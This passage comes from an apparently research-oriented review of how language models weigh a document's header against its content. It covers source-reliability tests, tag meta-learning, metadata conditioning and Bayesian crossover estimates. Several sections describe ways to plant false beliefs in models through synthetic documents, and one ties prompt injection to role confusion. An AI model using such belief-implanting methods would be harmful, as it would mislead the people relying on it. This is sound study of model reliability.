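In the summaries, the two documents no longer disagreed, so the models had no better alternative to the story's claim. Errors rose again for most models, and o3 did worse than GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and a typical failure was its summary that named the fan fiction's grant programme. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones may do better, so the direction of the results is more useful here than the exact figures. Models use the signs of a bad source much more to choose between claims than to leave a claim out.

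### News articles that look alike

Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction task with real news, using 413 pairs of articles on the same topic. One article in each pair came from Reuters and the other from a website that fact-checkers or Wikipedia had marked as unreliable. The researchers had a language model add a trivial detail about a person in the news to each article, in that article's style, so that the two details disagreed. In one pair, former US secretary of state Colin Powell wears a yellow shirt in one article and a pink shirt in the other. The prompt listed the Reuters article's source as reuters.com and the other's as unknown.

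Error rates rose from an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents to 28.8% on real news for GPT-4o, from 32.3% to 43.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 9.3% to 24.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers attribute this to the real articles all being written as news, which made it harder for the models to tell the good source from the bad one by style than to tell a newspaper from 4chan.

This is the closest the SMeL Test comes to separating the address from the style, because the labels still differed when the styles were the same. But the synthetic averages include many other pairs of sources. The synthetic pair of a New York Times article and a text of unknown source is a better comparison, because its labels are nearly the same as those of the real pairs. On that pair, GPT-4o was wrong 16.8% of the time and Gemini 6.7%, so their errors rose even more steeply than the averages suggest. Llama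 was wrong 43.0% of the time, practically the same as on real news. GPT-4o and Gemini therefore seem to have relied on style for part of their success, but there is no sign that Llama did.

Nearly all of Gemini's 24% error rate came from "I don't know" replies, which it gave in 22% of the real cases. It hardly ever gave the unreliable article's version. When the researchers asked it to explain these replies, it usually rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy. So when the articles were alike in style, Gemini could rate the sources correctly from the label but often still didn't choose an answer.

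The real and synthetic tests differ in subject as well as style, with questions about shirts and watches in one and about budgets and death tolls in the other. Ahdritz and Kleiman also caution that GPT-4o cannot imitate each source perfectly, so imitations may not fairly test a model that judges documents by fine details of wording rather than by address. Every synthetic document also had an address that matched its style, so the error rates cannot show whether a model was using the address or the style. Swapping the addresses would test this. If a model rejected a story's figure under fanfiction.net but accepted the same figure from the same story under britannica.com, it would be following the header.

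### When a label and a style disagree

Chat models receive conversations in which tags mark who wrote each part. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that when a tag disagreed with the style of the text under it, the models' internal representations followed the style. This is the most direct evidence for the content view, but it may not apply to an angry forum post under an encyclopedia's address. A role tag identifies a speaker, not a publisher or a date. A model could also represent the post internally as forum text while the address still affected its answer about the Eiffel Tower.

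## The case that each signal counts by its past reliability

Korbak and colleagues' quality tags worked better than the comment asking Codex for correct code. This makes sense if a model weighs each signal by how well it predicted text in training, because training included many more examples of the tags than of the comment.

The reliability view predicts in advance how much text it should take to outweigh a header, given how often such headers are wrong. This matters because it's easy to explain results by reliability afterwards.

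### Two sources and a header that is sometimes wrong

Suppose half of the training documents come from source A, an encyclopedia, and half from source B, a forum. Every document has a header naming one of the two, and a fraction e of the headers in each group is wrong. A document under header A is then either a correctly labelled encyclopedia entry or a mislabelled forum post. Because the groups are the same size, the odds are (1 − e) to e in favour of the encyclopedia before the model reads the document's content.

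Each token then changes the odds. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply them by the token's probability in an encyclopedia entry divided by its probability in a forum post. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds of A against B are

log₂((1 − e)/e) + Σ log₂(p(token | A) / p(token | B)),

where the sum runs over all the tokens so far, and each probability also depends on the tokens before it. The first term is the header's contribution and the sum is the content's. A positive total favours the encyclopedia, and each extra bit doubles the odds.

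If 1% of headers are wrong, the header provides log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits, of evidence. Suppose the angry Eiffel Tower post favours the forum by an average of 0.1 bit per token, which means that a typical token is about 7% more probable on a forum than in an encyclopedia. The content then outweighs the header after 67 tokens. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates.

| Share of headers that are wrong | Value of the header in bits | Tokens needed to overtake it at 0.1 bit each |
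|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 32 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 67 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 133 |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 200 |

A header that is wrong once in a million documents makes ten thousand times fewer errors than one that is wrong in 1% of them, but the content needs only about three times as many tokens to outweigh it. This is because the header's weight grows with the logarithm of its odds of being right, while the content's weight grows with every token that points the same way. On this view, a model follows a reliable header when the text is short but follows the content once the text is long enough.

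The change is gradual because the model's prediction for the next token mixes what an encyclopedia would print with what a forum user would write, weighted by the current odds. With a 1% error rate, the two have about equal weight after 67 tokens, and the forum has 99% of the weight after 133. If the model starts writing near the midpoint, it could write in either style, and whatever it writes becomes further evidence, so a calm sentence would make the next one more likely to be calm.

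The figure of 0.1 bit is only an illustration ("Whether longer text weakens the header" covers actual measurements). Real evidence is also spread unevenly across the text. A single phrase that is a thousand times more common on forums provides 10 bits, enough to outweigh a header with a 1% error rate. The post's opening words, "are you people actually serious??", might well be enough before the model reaches the mention of the Eiffel Tower.

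### The assumptions behind the rule

The assumption of equal numbers matters a lot. Suppose forum posts were 100 times as common as encyclopedia entries, and 1% of them had the wrong header. About half of the documents under the encyclopedia header would then be forum posts. The header would still shift the odds by 6.6 bits, but that would only cancel out the greater frequency of forum posts. The first few tokens of a post would then be enough to identify it as one.

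The rule also assumes that a mislabelled forum post reads like any other forum post, and that each document comes from a single source. The second assumption fails if an encyclopedia entry quotes an angry forum post at length. The rule would count every quoted token as evidence that the document came from a forum, whereas a better model would predict that the quotation will end and the entry will resume.

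For web addresses, the relevant error rate e is the share of pages at an encyclopedia's address that read like forum posts. The address itself is almost never literally wrong, because the program that collects web pages records where each one came from. None of the experiments described so far measured e, and without that figure and an estimate of the evidence per token, the rule can fit almost any result.

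The rule describes an ideal predictor that has learned all of these probabilities exactly, and it covers only the guess about the source. That guess largely determines how a base model continues the text, but whether the model should believe an unfamiliar date in the text also depends on how often each source gets dates right. If encyclopedias are right 99% of the time and forum posts 80%, even a complete switch from one inferred source to the other only moves the probability that the date is right between 80% and 99%.

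### Headers that training never contained

If e is exactly zero, the header provides infinite evidence, and no amount of text could outweigh it. But a model can't learn an error rate of zero from a finite number of documents. If it is trained on 10,000 documents under a header and all of them match, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the usual 95% confidence limit). At that rate, the header provides 11.7 bits of evidence, as much as 117 tokens of the angry post.

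A more basic difficulty is that some pairings of header and text, such as a header dated 2040 above an ordinary news article, never occur in any current model's training documents. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, the average penalty for poor predictions on those documents. Such a pairing adds nothing to the loss, so two models can have the same loss and treat the pairing in opposite ways.

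Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, discuss future dates at length because they wanted to know whether a language model could predict research that people have not done yet. They treat the model as a predictor of whatever its developers' data collection would pick up. Any prompt is then an observation from which the model infers what kind of world produced it. A header is one more observation, and they argue that a web address in the metadata is better evidence than a newspaper's name in the text, though someone could still have faked or mislabelled it.

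A model that reasons like this might accept the 2040 article's date and write what it expects the news to be in 2040. It might instead decide that a present-day author wrote the article as fiction, or treat the date as a mistake and continue the article as if it came from this year. The training loss doesn't favour any of these interpretations, so the outcome depends on how the model happens to generalise.

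Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of the time mostly wrote present-day text presented as coming from the future. Their evidence was informal. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when they told it to write from a future date. They also showed text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether each was authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. Only the date in the header changed, not the text, and it clearly affected the model's answers, though erratically. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when the date was 2100.

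Some of these excerpts did contain a real conflict, and the model missed it. It accepted an article about the Democrats' success in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when there are no midterms, and an article about snow in New York dated July. In these cases the model doesn't seem to have compared the date with the text. However, the researchers give no counts, and they removed an example with a future date from their paper after deciding that the effect wasn't clearly real. The models are also several generations old.

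The two-source rule has another problem when a header and its content are very unlikely to appear together, because the best explanation may be neither source. A model given a video in which objects subtly break the laws of physics may treat it as a scene from an animated film. Similarly, a model given a sufficiently improbable document may treat it as a prompt written to get a particular answer. For example, it could treat an encyclopedia address above a rant as a test of whether models follow headers, especially if its training data included descriptions of such tests.

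A chess example from the same paper shows that the header and the content together can point to a source that neither would identify alone. An exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from top human players if it is dated 1990, but from a computer if it is dated 2022. The model needs the date to interpret the moves, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two signals the model followed.

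Hubinger and colleagues recommend that developers keep training metadata as accurate as possible, but consider false metadata acceptable in prompts afterwards. Accurate training metadata keeps e low, which gives a header in a prompt as much weight as possible. They also suggest training a model on documents in order of date, so that predicting later text becomes a familiar task. However, the model would mostly train on short jumps ahead and might not be able to predict text from fourteen years later.

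Another of their suggestions would make header conflicts much easier to study. Developers could insert metadata at random points in the training documents instead of always putting it at the top. A researcher could then stop anywhere in a text, open a metadata tag and see which address or date the model predicts. Doing this after every sentence of the Eiffel Tower post would show directly when the model stops predicting the encyclopedia address.

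The paper contains a crude example of such a reading. GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by crediting "an AI writer". When the researchers put the start of the byline before the article, the model filled in the name Sophia. The article's text may have changed the model's guess about who wrote it, or bylines may be more common at the end of an article when an AI wrote it. The researchers took one sample with each byline position.

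### Random strings with a good or bad record

A proper test of the reliability view has to control how often a header is right. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) did this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using headers that had no prior meaning. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages on facts about 4,000 famous people.

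In the first stage, the researchers replaced most of the names with made-up aliases. Some training documents were questions with answers, such as one that asked what "xyz" did and gave the answer "Queen". Others were definitions that linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz Cleopatra", and each began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. Definitions with one tag were always true, so the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra. Definitions with the other tag were always false, so one might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK. Because the definitions and questions were separate documents, the model could learn how reliable each tag was only by connecting them.

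In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. This stage had no questions, so the model gained nothing in training by trusting one tag more than the other. The researchers then asked it about the new aliases, and it answered better when the definition had come under the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. The model predicted the wording of the definitions about equally well under both tags, so it had learned the ones under the unreliable tag but made less use of them in its answers.

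The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how much to learn from each source although nobody designed the training to teach it to. This result is the clearest evidence that a header's reliability in training affects what a model internalises later. But the second stage contained no conflict, because nothing in the training data contradicted the new definitions.

The tags and the content conflicted when the researchers varied the tags' reliability in the first stage. The good tag marked true definitions only some of the time, and the bad tag marked false ones equally often. When both tags were right half the time, the model ignored them and internalised whichever definitions fitted the answers. As the tags became more reliable, the gap between how well the model internalised definitions under each tag grew. At 95% reliability, the tag mattered more than the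 facts, and the model internalised false definitions under the good tag more than true definitions under the bad one.

This is more weight than the two-source rule would give the tag. A tag that is right 95% of the time is worth 4.2 bits. The training data also contained five answered questions about each alias, on matters such as gender, nationality and century of birth, and together these should nearly always outweigh the tag. If the answers describe a nineteenth-century French politician, the alias can't stand for Cleopatra, however reliable the tag has been. The tag probably got extra weight because the researchers tested the model by asking for the name behind the alias. The definition states a name, while the answers help only if the model combines several documents and works out whom they describe. So a header may have a larger advantage over contradicting evidence scattered across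 other documents than over evidence in the text right below it.

One result doesn't fit this account. In the second stage, some definitions had a tag that the model had never seen. If the model weighed sources by their past reliability, its performance with the new tag should fall between its performance with the reliable and unreliable ones. But when the researchers asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. They write that they can't explain this. When they combined both stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag, as expected.

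A tag that already introduces a thousand other aliases may make each new one harder to recall, but that is speculation. The experiment shows that a good record is better than a bad one, but not that it is better than no record, which is the comparison that matters for a developer deciding whether to add headers to trusted documents.

The tag seems to have its effect when the model learns a definition, rather than when it answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to use the model's internal state during a question about an alias to identify the tag that had introduced the alias. The classifier failed, which suggests that the model wasn't retrieving the tag to determine whether to use the definition. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definitions, so the method can work. If this is right, a misleading header in training does lasting damage, because the model can't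 later discount the claim when evidence shows that the source was unreliable.

The same thing can happen within a prompt. In a separate run, the researchers put each definition directly above the relevant question. The model learned to use definitions with the good tag and ignore those with the bad tag, and it did the same for aliases it had never seen.

The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about one billion parameters. The researchers also found it in Llama 2 and in an image-recognition network they trained on grids of digits. On the direct question about names, it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. That fits a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" from training on "A is B". Even a header with an excellent record therefore can't make a model internalise a claim stated in the wrong order. The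 researchers acknowledge that all of these results come from toy data, and they have no full explanation of the mechanism.

### Invented newspapers and the majority

Later the same year, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Formality is Favored*, using headers that look more like real ones. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on short biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Some biographies began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers belonged to two groups, which gave conflicting details about each person, such as birthplace, university and employer.

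For some of the people, the researchers added biographies that named no newspaper and mostly agreed with one group. For the others, the model saw only the two conflicting biographies, so it could choose between them only by the newspapers' names. The researchers then checked which version the model found more probable. When the extra biographies had supported both groups equally, the model favoured each group about equally often. The more they had favoured one group, the more the model preferred that group's claims about the people who had no extra biographies.

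In another version, every biography cited the same newspaper, "Global News", but one group cited volume numbers below 1,000 and the other cited numbers above. The model learned this distinction too, although it had to compare numbers to do so. A model might similarly learn that a website's pages were reliable up to a certain year.

Li and colleagues also tested style, which bears most directly on the question of header against content. Without any newspaper names or extra biographies, the model preferred a claim from a biography in newspaper style to one in the style of a novel in 63.9% of cases, and correctly spelled biographies to badly spelled ones in 59.5%. These preferences came from its original training, in which the researchers suspect newspaper prose agreed with other documents more often than fiction did.

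When they then added biographies that supported the newspaper-style and novel-style versions equally, the preference disappeared. When nine out of ten supported the novel-style version, the model came to prefer claims from novels. So a model can learn to trust or distrust a style in the same way it learns to trust or distrust a newspaper's name. This is good support for the reliability view, which treats the header and the style as the same kind of evidence.

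The researchers never combined the two, however, by putting the name of a trusted newspaper above a biography in a distrusted style. That would have been a true header conflict. Because they controlled both signals' records, they could also have used it to check whether the weights add up as the rule predicts.

In both experiments, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the other training documents, whether or not it is correct. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to trust a source because a popular conspiracy theory or a common misunderstanding supports it. If enough web pages said the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, a forum that repeated the error would gain credibility with the model, and an encyclopedia that gave the correct year, 1889, would lose some.

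*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this kind of learning as a search for the best explanation. When one source's statements keep matching what the model reads elsewhere, the simplest hypothesis is that the source is reliable. This interpretation describes the behaviour well, but it doesn't predict the result with the unfamiliar tag any better than the other accounts do.

### A marker for useful text among junk

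A header can also have a record of usefulness. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic biographies and measured how many bits of fact each model stored per parameter. They wanted to know how much less fact a model stores when most of its training data isn't worth remembering.

To find out, they made one eighth of the training text useful and seven eighths junk. The useful part covered a limited set of people, and each of their facts appeared 100 times during training. The junk had the same form but covered 100 million people, so any given person would rarely appear even once. The wording of a single biography didn't show which part it belonged to. The table shows how far the models' capacity for useful facts fell, compared with training on 100 exposures and no junk.

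| Times the model saw each useful fact | Useful text unmarked | Useful text marked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times lower | 2 times lower |
| 300 | 3 times lower | No loss |
| 600 | 1.5 times lower | not given |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times lower | not given |

The marker was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. The model had to learn for itself that only facts after the marker recurred, and it then learned the marked facts far more efficiently. Junk that only repeated the facts of 1,000 people did no harm even without a marker, presumably because the model quickly learned those facts and had nothing left to store.

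Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that developers should put the site's name in front of their training documents, since models would learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge. That goes further than their experiment, which used one perfectly accurate marker for all the useful text. Real sites mix useful and useless pages, and many of the millions of sites have too few pages to show how reliable they are. Later researchers got mixed results from web addresses and other headers ("The case that the header decides"), which suggests that the benefit is much smaller in practice.

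The experiment also didn't include a conflict. The marker was never wrong, and the biographies after it appeared more often than the junk but were no truer. The result gives the reliability view limited support, since it shows that a model can learn a header's value from training alone and use it to determine what to store. A test of conflict would need to put the marker on a few junk biographies late in training and check whether the model remembered them unusually well.

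### Warnings that a model understands but does not use

If a header's influence depends on its past reliability, its literal meaning should matter less than one would think. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested something close to this by training models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, with a disclaimer at the top of each. One version used a short statement that the document was false, and another used a longer preamble listing the false parts. In both versions, the header denied what the text asserted.

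The disclaimers weakened the models' belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones. The models understood the disclaimers, since they easily recognised that a document was untrustworthy when the researchers showed it to them and asked. During training, they either didn't apply this ability or applied it and absorbed the claim anyway.

The reliability view could explain this result, even though the result seems to favour the content. A warning that a document is false should have been reliable in the past, since people rarely attach one to a true document. But nothing in this training penalised the model for believing the documents. In its first training stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model was given questions that it would get wrong if it relied on the bad tag. The models in *Believe It or Not* had only their earlier knowledge to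 contradict the claims, and that knowledge was strong for the egregious facts and weak for the plausible ones. This would explain why the disclaimers worked only for the egregious facts.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found something similar when they skipped the first stage and used the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model was better at naming the person behind an alias when the definition had said "is", but it was no better at answering questions about that person's life. The random strings, which had acquired their meaning through training, affected answers to both kinds of question.

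Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest how long a track record a tag needs. After training on only 100 facts, their model treated an unseen tagged fact as its own knowledge in 65% of answers to simple questions, compared with 86% after ten thousand. Adding documents about the same facts helped less than adding new facts. With 40 training facts, the share on a different set of test facts was 28% when the model saw 100 documents per fact and 32% when it saw 500. This would make sense if each new fact is a separate test of the tag, while another document about the same fact adds little.

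They also included true facts in the tagged documents, because a tag that only ever appeared above falsehoods might have become a sign that the text below was false. They had to keep the training steps small. When they doubled the step size, the model began to believe false facts even without the tag, so the header no longer controlled whether it believed the content.

The tag worked less well for facts dated after the model's original training data ended. The model tended to attribute these to the prompt rather than to its own knowledge, which Sutradhar and Roger put down to its having no earlier knowledge of the events. When a user objected twice and cited authoritative sources, the model was also more likely to back down on tagged facts than a model trained directly on the facts. No training document had ever contradicted the tag, so the model had learned that the tag was reliable but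 not what to do when another source disagreed.

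## Whether longer text weakens the header

On the reliability view, a model should follow a reliable header over a short text that contradicts it, but follow a long text over the header. No published study seems to have tested this directly by putting wrong headers above texts of different lengths. The closest studies leave the header out or replace it with an opening instruction or some other influence.

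### Artificial grammars with the header removed

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols generated by a grammar they controlled. The grammar starts with one symbol and, in each of five steps, replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, so a finished string has between 32 and 243 symbols. Each step has two possible sets of rules, and the program picks one at random to use for the whole string. The five choices give 32 combinations, which are a bit like 32 websites, each with its own style.

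The header has five tokens, one for each choice. The researchers trained models on headers that revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices, with blank tokens in the remaining places. Half of the training strings had five blanks, so every model also trained without header information. In the main tests, every header was blank, and the models had to complete a string from its beginning. The table gives the share of completed strings that obeyed the grammar.

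| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| One | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Three | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| All five | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

Given a five-token prompt, the model trained on full headers never produced a correct string, while the model trained without headers did so 81% of the time. The gap mostly closed by ten tokens and fully closed by 25. With longer prompts, the models trained on partial headers did slightly better than the model trained without headers, while the model trained on full headers only matched it.

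Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the five choices from each model's internal state. After five tokens, the classifiers did little better than chance on the models trained with three or five choices revealed, but notably better on the ordinary model. At 50 or 100 tokens, the difference had largely disappeared.

Their explanation is that a header-trained model without a header has to do two jobs. It has to guess the header from the text, and then predict what follows under that header. If x is the text so far, y the continuation and j a possible header, then

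p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(j | x) × p(y | x, j).

Training with headers gives the model plenty of practice at predicting y when it knows the source, p(y | x, j), but less at guessing the source from the text, because half of the time the header already gives it. The model guesses poorly from a short text, which leads to a poor prediction, but a long text makes the source easy to guess, so the model can use what it learned about each source.

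One of the researchers' results doesn't fit this explanation well. Without a header, all the models had nearly the same average penalty for wrong next-token predictions. The researchers suggest that a better second factor made up for a worse first one. If so, the header-trained models should do worse early in a string and better later, but the penalties matched at every position they checked, including the fifth token (0.887 for both the ordinary model and the one trained on full headers). The accuracy test is far more sensitive, because a single wrong symbol makes a string ungrammatical. It's still odd that such similar predictions led to 81% correct strings in one model and none in the other.

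The accuracy test also accepts a string that switches between the two rule sets partway through, so it doesn't check whether the model stayed with the source of the prompt. The classifiers are better evidence on that point.

These tests used blank headers but never false ones, so they can't measure how well a model notices text that contradicts its header. A model trained on full headers may be slow to notice, because it gets so little from the first few tokens, but it could also be very good at spotting text that doesn't fit the header. Conflicts in these grammars would also differ from conflicts in real documents, because a wrong header can make a string impossible, while an angry post under an encyclopedia's address is only unlikely.

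### Web addresses and longer prompts

Models trained on real web pages show a weaker version of the same pattern. Fan and colleagues tested their model trained with web addresses by leaving the header empty and asking questions with and without five worked examples above each one. The model averaged 46.9 over nine benchmarks without the examples and 47.8 with them. An ordinary model averaged 46.7 in both cases.

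They conclude that training on addresses helps only with longer prompts, and see this as confirmation of the grammar experiment. The averages exaggerate the contrast. With bare questions, the address-trained model was already ahead on seven of the nine benchmarks, but 2.7 points behind on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. Without Winogrande, its lead was 0.6 points on bare questions and roughly doubled to 1.2 points with worked examples. Besides lengthening the prompt, worked examples show the model what a good answer looks like, which ordinary text of the same length wouldn't do.

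Fan and colleagues then put a matching address above the five examples, and the average rose from 47.8 to 48.3, so the header still helped a little when the prompt already made the task obvious. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a quiz address had helped much less when the prompt contained worked examples. Both studies used headers that suited the questions, so they show how much a correct header adds to a longer prompt but not how much text it would take for a model to stop following a wrong one.

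### Examples against an opposing push

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured a crossover in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, but their prompts had no header. They asked instruction-tuned models whether a given statement was something the model would say. Before the question, they placed up to 128 similar questions, each answered as someone with a certain trait, such as psychopathy or narcissism, would answer it. With enough examples, the models switched from answering against the trait to answering in line with it.

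The researchers also pushed the models towards or away from the trait by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal state. They proposed that the push and the examples simply add up (I have changed some of the letters):

log-odds of the trait = b + s·m + k·N^(1−α).

Here b is the model's starting inclination, which is negative for an unwelcome trait. The push has strength m, and s is its effect per unit. N is the number of examples and k the strength of their evidence. The last constant, α, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later examples count for less. The model is undecided when the total is zero, which happens at

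N* = (−(b + s·m) / k)^(1/(1−α)).

The constants were fitted at some strengths of push and used to predict the models' behaviour at others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.98, and between predicted and actual crossover points it was 0.97. For two other small models, the crossover correlations were 0.91 and 0.97. The answers changed slowly at first, then quickly around the crossover, and then levelled off. A push moved this curve to the left or right. A 70-billion-parameter Llama behaved the same way but needed only a few examples.

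In the two-source rule, the header also adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the text says. These results make it more plausible that a model can add a fixed amount to growing evidence. They don't show that a header works this way, because a header is itself text, which a model can reinterpret or lose track of. Even the vector stopped working as described when the push was very strong, and the answers moved towards chance.

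The examples in these prompts also all pointed the same way. The formula describes averages over 100 random selections of examples, so a single document could cross over much earlier or later.

### Evidence that grows more slowly than the text

The earlier estimate of 67 tokens for the angry post assumed a constant 0.1 bit of evidence per token, but in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. They based this on earlier findings that each new example improves a model's predictions by less than the one before. If the nth example contributes an amount proportional to n^(−α), the total after N examples is roughly proportional to N^(1−α). They adapted the derivation from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), where it concerned the amount of training data rather than prompt length.

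This greatly changes a crossover estimate. The next table repeats the earlier calculation, assuming that N tokens provide 0.1 × N^(1−α) bits of evidence. The values of α are only illustrative, and Bigelow and colleagues counted whole examples, not tokens.

| Share of headers that are wrong | Tokens needed if α = 0 | If α = 0.25 | If α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67 | about 270 | about 4,400 |
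| 0.1% | 100 | about 460 | about 9,900 |
| One in a million | 200 | about 1,160 | about 39,700 |

With α at 0.5, a model would still follow a header that is wrong 1% of the time after several pages of contradicting text. The header's reliability would also matter more. Reducing its error rate from 1% to one in a million would multiply the crossover length by nine instead of three. Without a measured α for the kind of text in question, an estimate in tokens is very unreliable.

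Slower growth isn't necessarily a mistake by the model. After three sentences of shouting in a post, a fourth adds little evidence about the post's source. The two-source rule already allows for this, and only the assumption of a constant 0.1 bit conflicts with it.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, interpret α this way, as diminishing returns from similar observations. They used nearly the same formula for a base model that read conflicting evidence in a single text. They arranged 16 words in a grid or a ring and generated walks in which each word was a neighbour of the previous one. Then they mixed 100-token stretches from the two layouts. The more of the text came from the ring, the longer the model took to predict neighbours in the grid. Part of this delay arises because a larger share of ring tokens leaves a smaller share of grid tokens.

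When the model read an even mix of walks through two layouts of the same words, its internal state contained both layouts at once, and the researchers could separate them. A model might similarly represent both kinds of source when a forum post appears under an encyclopedia's address. Kowalyshyn and colleagues think the model both inferred the layouts and copied word pairs it had just seen. If that is also true of ordinary documents, copying should favor the content over the header, because the header contains almost nothing to copy.

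### A stated bias and a run of coin flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used something closer to a header. They opened a prompt by stating how often a coin lands on heads, then measured the probability a model gave to heads on the next flip. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, mostly regardless of the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated figure a bit better, mainly when it was 0% or 100%.

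Listing actual flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias. The researchers compared the two methods separately and did not test a stated bias together with flips that contradicted it.

In another test, the coin favoured heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. A standard Bayesian calculation counts every flip equally, so it adapts slowly to the change. The models' predictions fitted better with a calculation that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a discount factor after each new flip. The best-fitting factor was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version. Across all eight models, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Instruction tuning lowered it in two of the three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models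 and raised it in the third.

If a flip's weight is multiplied by a constant factor d with each new flip, all past flips together never weigh more than 1/(1 − d) fresh ones. That limit is about eight flips for the base Llama and two for the tuned one. The effect on a header depends on whether its weight fades too. If it fades like that of an old flip, the base Llama would give the header only 8% of its original weight after 20 flips, and the content would soon outweigh it. If the header keeps its weight while the content fades, the content's total weight is limited and could never exceed that of a strong enough header.

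I wouldn't apply these numbers to prose. Favouring recent flips made sense because the coin had changed, but a document usually has the same source throughout. The test does show, though, that a model's evidence need not keep accumulating as the text gets longer, whereas the simple crossover calculation assumes that it does.

### Opening instructions in long conversations

A header's influence might also weaken with distance, even if nothing contradicts it. The best evidence comes from instructions at the start of a conversation, which are in the same position as a header but specify what the model should do rather than where a text comes from.

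In a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues (not the paper with invented newspapers), a model drifted significantly from its opening instructions within eight rounds of conversation, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that the model was LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself. The proposed cause is that a model pays less attention to the opening as the conversation gets longer. That sounds plausible, but Gupta and colleagues found practically no correlation between the attention a model gave to a group of coin flips and the quality of its estimate, so less attention to a header might not mean less influence.

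*ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 newer models from ten organisations through long programming sessions and checked whether they kept their usual assistant manner. In a closer look at when the drift began, some models drifted almost immediately, some after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Summarising earlier parts of the conversation to shorten it did not reliably undo the drift, so length alone can't explain it. On the researchers' tests, restating the instruction worked as well as their own remedy.

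Training often repeats the header within long documents. Keskar and colleagues did this with their control codes, and Fan and colleagues put the header at the start of each sequence of up to 4,096 tokens. Neither model had to use a header from further away, so training did not prepare them for a single address at the top of a very long page.

In most of these conversations, nothing contradicted the instruction. An exception is a study by Camassa and Shiller (2026), summarised in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026). They gave models an instruction followed by repeated examples that broke it, and found that models can switch from obeying the instruction to continuing the pattern. Standard tests of ability did not predict well which models would switch. This is probably the closest parallel to a model following a document's text instead of its header.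 But a model may reasonably infer from repeated violations of an instruction that the user wants the pattern, and a wrong address gives it no such reason.

### Opinions after long reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models 51 political questions before and after they read conservative or progressive works up to 80,000 words long. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude 4 Sonnet 18.4% and GPT-5 13.5%. Not all changes went in the direction of the text. GPT-5's answers moved a net 7.2 percentage points towards conservative positions after conservative reading, and 1.4 points towards progressive ones after progressive reading.

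The researchers tested the effect of length on four models, using four books cut to 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens. With the conservative books, longer excerpts generally changed more answers. With the progressive books, a model that hadn't shifted after a shorter excerpt generally didn't shift after a longer one. This counts against the idea that enough text always overrides the header, but the models leaned progressive to begin with, so those books had less to change.

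When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude over two to ten rounds, their stated opinions changed early, while the actions they chose kept changing as the conversation went on. A header could likewise stop affecting a model's answers at one text length and its actions at another.

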